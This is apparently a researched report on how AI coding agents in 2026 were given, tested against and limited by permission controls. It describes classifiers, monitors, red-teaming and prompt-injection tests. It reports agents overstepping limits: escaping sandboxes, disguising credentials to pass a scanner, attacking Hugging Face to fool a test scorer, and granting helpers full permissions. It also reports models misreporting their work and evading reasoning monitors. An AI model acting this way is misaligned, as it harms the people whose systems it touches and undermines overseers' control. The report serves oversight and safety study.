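Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at the sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A model graded them for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

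This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons that measures overreach in ordinary work, but the sessions are not a fair sample because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, and the extra flagged sessions were harmless, the whole gap could appear even if the two modes caused the same number of accidents.

Users also chose their own mode, some according to the risk. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who prefers auto mode but switches to checking each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Habits like his put the highest-stakes sessions in the manual group. Auto mode also doesn't support some older models, so the manual group may have contained more of the models most likely to overreach.

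Anthropic could have removed much of this uncertainty by assigning the modes at random. Because it did not, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode prevents accidents, though it counts against the fear that auto mode was causing many more of them.

### Red-teaming by two outside firms

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, covering data theft, threats to safety and many other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

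On those unseen attacks, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, but if the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% does not estimate the classifier's miss rate in real use.

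Anthropic said it strengthened the classifier because of Apollo's findings. It did this while preparing to remove the prompts.

The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic, and attempted each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

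The results without either reviewer suggest that the difference between the products came mostly from the models, not from Anthropic's classifier. In bypass mode, the newest Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Sol's rate in full access mode was 19.03%, and Auto-review appears to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

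Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tools, so the comparison left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and the effect of that on the comparison is hard to predict. Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. The test used the versions available on July 17, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

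### Evidence about the reviewer

None of these results shows how often Claude would attempt something dangerous on its own. In the tester study someone else supplied the dangerous command, so the result would have been the same even if Claude had become much more reckless over the summer. The two firms likewise supplied the attacks. The flagged sessions contain Claude's own overreach, but their rates also depend on the mode, the user and which sessions the safety system chose.

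Three internal examples from Anthropic show that the tendency persisted, although auto mode blocked the action each time. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. During another long session, it attempted a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An employee who wanted read-only access to billing nearly got full administrative control.

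Evidence of this kind supports fewer human approvals. Anthropic was choosing between a person and a classifier as the reviewer, and removing a reviewer who misses most of the dangerous commands adds little risk. A finding that a model overreaches shows that the agent needs a reviewer, but not which of the two would do the job better.

The new default therefore has a stated link to Anthropic's tests of the control and of users' attention. The rating is "no link found" for findings about the model's own propensity, based on the August post with its October update, the Claude Opus 5 system card and the late November documentation. User demand was partly the trigger, since Anthropic said the mode was meant in part to meet people's wish not to be interrupted.

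### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 5

The Opus 5 card is dated July 24, two weeks before the announcement. For part of it, Anthropic had other models probe Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions and score its behaviour. Reckless tool use was significantly down, continuing an improvement Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.8. In June, however, Anthropic had still found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Opus 5 also ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did, and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

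In one simulated session, Opus 5 received a reminder that auto mode was "not a license to destroy" and that deleting data needed the user's confirmation in the current turn. Opus 5 referred to the reminder in its reasoning, but decided that the user's earlier message, "clean up the batch", was enough authorisation, and deleted 120 jobs. Under its rules, the classifier must not accept such a general request as permission, though it had made the same kind of mistake in March.

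In another case, a policy check stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a production table. The model could have asked the user to run the command, but it used a workaround instead. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions, which suggested that the model treated the user as having already approved, though the user had not. Anthropic ran this analysis largely on an early version of the model.

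Anthropic also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found frequent "scope creep", especially in coding. Opus 5 added fixes, tests and new files that nobody had asked for. One user asked only for an explanation of some code, and the model found a bug, fixed it and added six tests. In every episode a reviewer read in full, the model disclosed what it had added, though sometimes only in part.

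Auto mode does little about this common, milder form of overreach, because edits inside the project normally skip the classifier. Manual mode would have shown users each edit first and let them refuse it, though most might have accepted the extra changes, given how many prompts people approve.

Other findings in the card support giving Opus 5 more freedom. Anthropic introduced a measure of how often a model proceeds without a required human approval, and Opus 5 did at least as well as the earlier models tested, within the margin of error. In a separate test, it correctly concluded every time that it should leave a system alone. Anthropic did not use these results to justify the new default in its August post. It mentioned Opus 5 as a model suited to long tasks, which auto mode would make more practical.

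### The case for the change

The old default protected people less than its description suggested, because many users bypassed its prompts and the rest seldom refused one. Users can judge a proposal that merits attention, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than a long shell command, and people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

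The new default is also much more convenient. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and by morning it had produced three proposed code changes. Anthropic chose its customer examples for publicity, but even these customers take precautions. The Nuro engineer returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' work, and a manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

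Claude Code also has fixed protections against the kind of accident that Codex users suffered in July. No mode automatically approves a command recognised as deleting a whole home folder or system drive, though users who bypass permissions can turn off the resulting prompt. The classifier blocks a forced deletion if the command gives its target as a variable whose value isn't visible to the classifier. The agent can then retry with the actual location written out.

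### The case against it

Anthropic compared auto mode with an average reviewer. Someone who reads every command carefully may do far better than 13.6%, and they lose a safeguard unless they notice the change and reverse it. Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Critics also object to Claude Code's instructions to the model. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes a passage he found in the standing instructions before the August change. It told the model that the user was not watching and could not answer questions, and that it should "proceed without asking" on reversible actions that followed from the request. Milco was watching, with manual mode on, and was frustrated that the agent kept going in directions he had not approved. He wrote his own instructions to cancel the passage.

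The passage required the model to stop before destructive actions and real changes of scope, but it left the model to decide what counted as a change of scope, a judgement that Opus 5 often got wrong in training. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. A question such as "Do you mean the local branches or the remote ones?" can prevent overreach before there is any command to review, so discouraging such questions leaves more overreach for the classifier to catch.

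A classifier is also a difficult basis for company policy. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier works better than a tired reviewer but warns that any company control relying on a developer to approve each action would stop working on August 14. Anthropic concedes part of this in its configuration guide, explaining that a developer's own exception can override some of an organisation's block rules. Administrators who need a firm limit have to use a separate deny rule or turn auto mode off.

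Limits that a user states in conversation are even weaker. The classifier applies an instruction such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long session. Auto mode is meant for long unattended sessions, where this can happen. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was also a limit stated in conversation.

Some outside evidence is less favourable than Anthropic's. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of an earlier version on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits, which the classifier did not check. The two results differ so much partly because Anthropic planted obvious dangers in its test, while this one used tasks where it was unclear what the user had permitted.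 Outside researchers have also reported ways to bypass auto mode, and Willison (2026) recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

Anthropic could have kept a human prompt for a short list of irreversible actions and let the classifier handle the rest. Users can already set this up, but only by writing their own rules to force a prompt in auto mode. The tester study gives only limited support for making such prompts the default, because people refused just 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They might refuse more if prompts were rare and described in plain words what they were about to lose, but Anthropic did not test that.

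## Withheld releases and internal restrictions, July to December 2026

Developers responded to the most serious findings of 2026 mainly with internal changes to how they trained and tested models and who could use them. OpenAI was dealing with agents that broke out of its own test environments while Anthropic was preparing to remove most approval prompts from Claude Code. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model because the model tended to exceed its authority. One response, a monitor that can pause or end a GPT-6 Astra session, did reach customers by default.

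### Pausing a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Some staff had monitored access to it and saw failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around the restriction.

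In one case, the model had found a better method for a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the method publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already copied the idea. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner that had blocked it. The model told the user what it was doing, so this was overreach without deception.

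OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and made the agent's actions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

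Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI gave no counts and used the kind of case it had designed the safeguards to catch. In one of the misses, the model started a second copy of Codex with an option that switches off the sandbox and the approvals, although it didn't need to. That seems more serious than minor, because an agent that starts another agent also chooses its permissions.

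OpenAI linked the pause and the monitor to incidents in internal use rather than to an earlier evaluation. It said its evaluations had missed the behaviour.

### Agents that reached outside systems

On the day OpenAI published that account, it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the case at OpenAI's request, identified 1,200 agents that had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

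OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Its July 20 post had reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access to the long-running model. That may still be accurate, because the post concerned internal deployment and the attack came from an evaluation. But the monitor on internal deployment offered no protection against agents in evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model, which it has not named.

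Other testers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while testing seven models over 122 runs, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal.

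A stricter permission prompt in Codex or Claude Code would not have prevented the breaches during evaluations, because no customer was present to answer it and the models in the Hugging Face case ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The obvious fix was to contain the tests better. The behaviour still matters to customers, because an agent that tries to get around a barrier in a test may do the same on a programmer's computer.

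### Where OpenAI made changes

In August, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack, which had revealed a behavioral tendency, and Astra's cyber capability as reasons for tightening its safeguards. Most of the resulting changes therefore cannot be attributed to either alone.

| Where the change acted | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Taught the long-running model to remember instructions for longer | Incidents in internal use |
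| Test containment | Strengthened sandboxes, cut off internet access and monitored agents' reasoning more closely | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber capability |
| Internal access | Paused the long-running model | Incidents in internal use |
| Internal access | Paused work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra's cyber capability |
| Customer product | Added a monitor that can pause or end an Astra session | Experience of using Astra internally |
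| Customer product | Limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers | Astra's cyber capability |

The containment measures also included continuous security testing and fewer privileges for the systems involved, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside organisations that ran risky tests on Astra. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused until the new requirements were in place, but kept some smaller runs on hold.

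OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal measure that works much like the rule missing from the published safety frameworks. It says the company introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" before making Astra models broadly available to its staff as coding agents. A bad result on a test of the model's tendencies can therefore stop an internal release. OpenAI does not give a pass mark. The rule governs staff access to the model, and OpenAI states no effect on customers' settings.

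On September 20, an agent in training that OpenAI meant to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, far sooner than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

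### The monitor on customers' agents

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with a version of its internal monitor. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions in Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's main API, and checks for behaviour such as deletions nobody requested or transfers of sensitive data. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can read an explanation and choose to resume, with the monitor still running.

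The monitor is a product control that tightened a limit, and OpenAI turned it on by default. OpenAI wrote that its experience of deploying Astra internally "shaped" the safeguards for customers, and it named the monitor among them. The stated link to internal use is loose because OpenAI did not identify a particular finding. The internal precaution became a default for customers within weeks.

Unlike a permission prompt, the monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, it can send an alert but cannot pause anything, because no lasting record links the requests into one session. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor that depends on a model's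 written reasoning could therefore become less useful as models improve.

OpenAI had some reason to think Astra would need the monitor less than Sol. It simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour in 34 with Astra, compared with 73 with Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission across its connected services and turned off the requirement to approve each action, much as the long-running model had started Codex unprotected without asking.

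A new test of Auto-review is also encouraging. OpenAI started each run just after the reviewer had refused an action, then watched what the agent did next. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never tried to. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on it. The result covers only refusals of this kind.

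OpenAI also measured how much its written confirmation policy, which customers get by default, helps in simulated office work.

| Runs with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All types, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All types, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

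The instructions changed Sol's behaviour a lot but Astra's only a little, apparently because Astra's training already prevented most of the mistakes. OpenAI kept the policy on for Astra anyway. This was sensible, because one in 23 runs still included an unauthorised transaction in tests designed to provoke such mistakes.

### AISI's simulated attacks

On September 28, AISI published a less reassuring result from simulations of hard cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and other language models simulated every tool, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

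OpenAI's own test had given the opposite result. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets around very difficult hacking problems, and Sol made a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra made none. The results may differ because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks and so partly reflects Astra's greater skill. Astra may also have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut without learning the general rule. Neither test is a good basis for saying that Astra is generally more or less inclined to overreach than Sol.

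It is also unclear whether Astra believed the simulation was real. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes identified actual errors in them. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI pointed out in the system card that another developer's models had acted out of scope after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated, so a model that attacks only when it thinks its environment is fake may still attack a real one.

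The card, published 25 days before AISI's announcement, gives an earlier figure of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, which may explain the difference. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 in 500.

Astra also asked for permission in most of the runs. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after recognising that the reply was automatic. The older models never asked. Asking is an improvement, but it gives no protection if the harness replies automatically when the user is absent. A harness could instead treat the user's silence as a refusal for any action outside the stated scope.

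OpenAI did not connect any product limit to AISI's finding in the card's sections on internal deployment, alignment and safeguards, or in its safety overview. The new monitor might catch such an attack, but OpenAI based it on a system it already used internally and gave its own experience as the reason for it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on September 1 that Astra's most advanced cyber features would be restricted. That restriction followed from the model's Critical capability rating. Based on these documents, the rating for AISI's finding is "no link found".

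### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its result, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to put into ChatGPT and Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain's second reason was that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately tell the user what it had done.

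This is the strongest link in 2026 between a propensity evaluation and a developer's decision. Jain named the behaviour, said it fell short of a standard and gave that as the reason for withholding the model. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks, so skill was not the problem. The decision also halted a launch OpenAI had planned to make within weeks, whereas companies often cite tests to support launches they want.

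The evidence consists of an executive's remarks to the press, which did not include a score, a description of the tests or the level the model had to reach. Other pressures may also have contributed to the decision. The September 20 incident had happened eight days earlier, although it involved a different model, and OpenAI's chief executive had just endorsed calls for slower development. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and planned to release more soon, so it had not stopped releasing models altogether.

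OpenAI had made the opposite decision in July, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol after finding that Sol overreached more often than GPT-5.5. The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been larger, but outsiders cannot check this without the scores. Between the two decisions, the Hugging Face attack and the losses of Codex users' files probably also made OpenAI less willing to release another model that exceeded its instructions in evaluations.

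The two problems also needed different remedies. A sandbox or a required approval can limit an agent that exceeds its scope, so OpenAI could in principle have released the model with narrower permissions. False reports are harder to address with such controls, because a user supervising an agent relies partly on its account of what it did. Since the model had both problems, withholding it was reasonable.

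Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for stopping before a task is complete, but found it difficult to keep a persistent agent within its limits. The same persistence had led the long-running model to leave its sandbox, and OpenAI had suspected that it contributed to Sol's overreach. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up, so developers will remain under pressure to train for persistence. OpenAI said it would investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

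Shelving the release did not change any permissions. Customers kept the models they already had, with the same sandboxes, approvals and monitor. The release decision is rated as having a stated link to propensity findings. The rating for default permissions is "no link found", based on Jain's published remarks and press accounts of the decision.

### Safety cases and the next Astra

The pauses of August and September did not settle what evidence OpenAI should need before continuing to train or release its most capable models. The requirements OpenAI described in November include safety cases, which AISI defines as structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting.

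A safety case for training would mostly concern isolation and monitoring, since there is no customer yet, while a safety case for a product could depend on the product's defaults. For example, OpenAI might argue that an agent is safe because Codex confines it to a project folder. OpenAI would then have to reconsider that argument before loosening the limit. This requirement would tie propensity findings to permissions more firmly than a general promise to review safeguards, provided that OpenAI said which defaults its argument relied on.

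By December, AISI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and typically needed about 15 hours.

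The models had been told to break into that network, so the test measured their skill and doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the scope problem that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The result makes that problem more urgent, because an agent that can defeat a hardened network can do far more damage when it exceeds its instructions.
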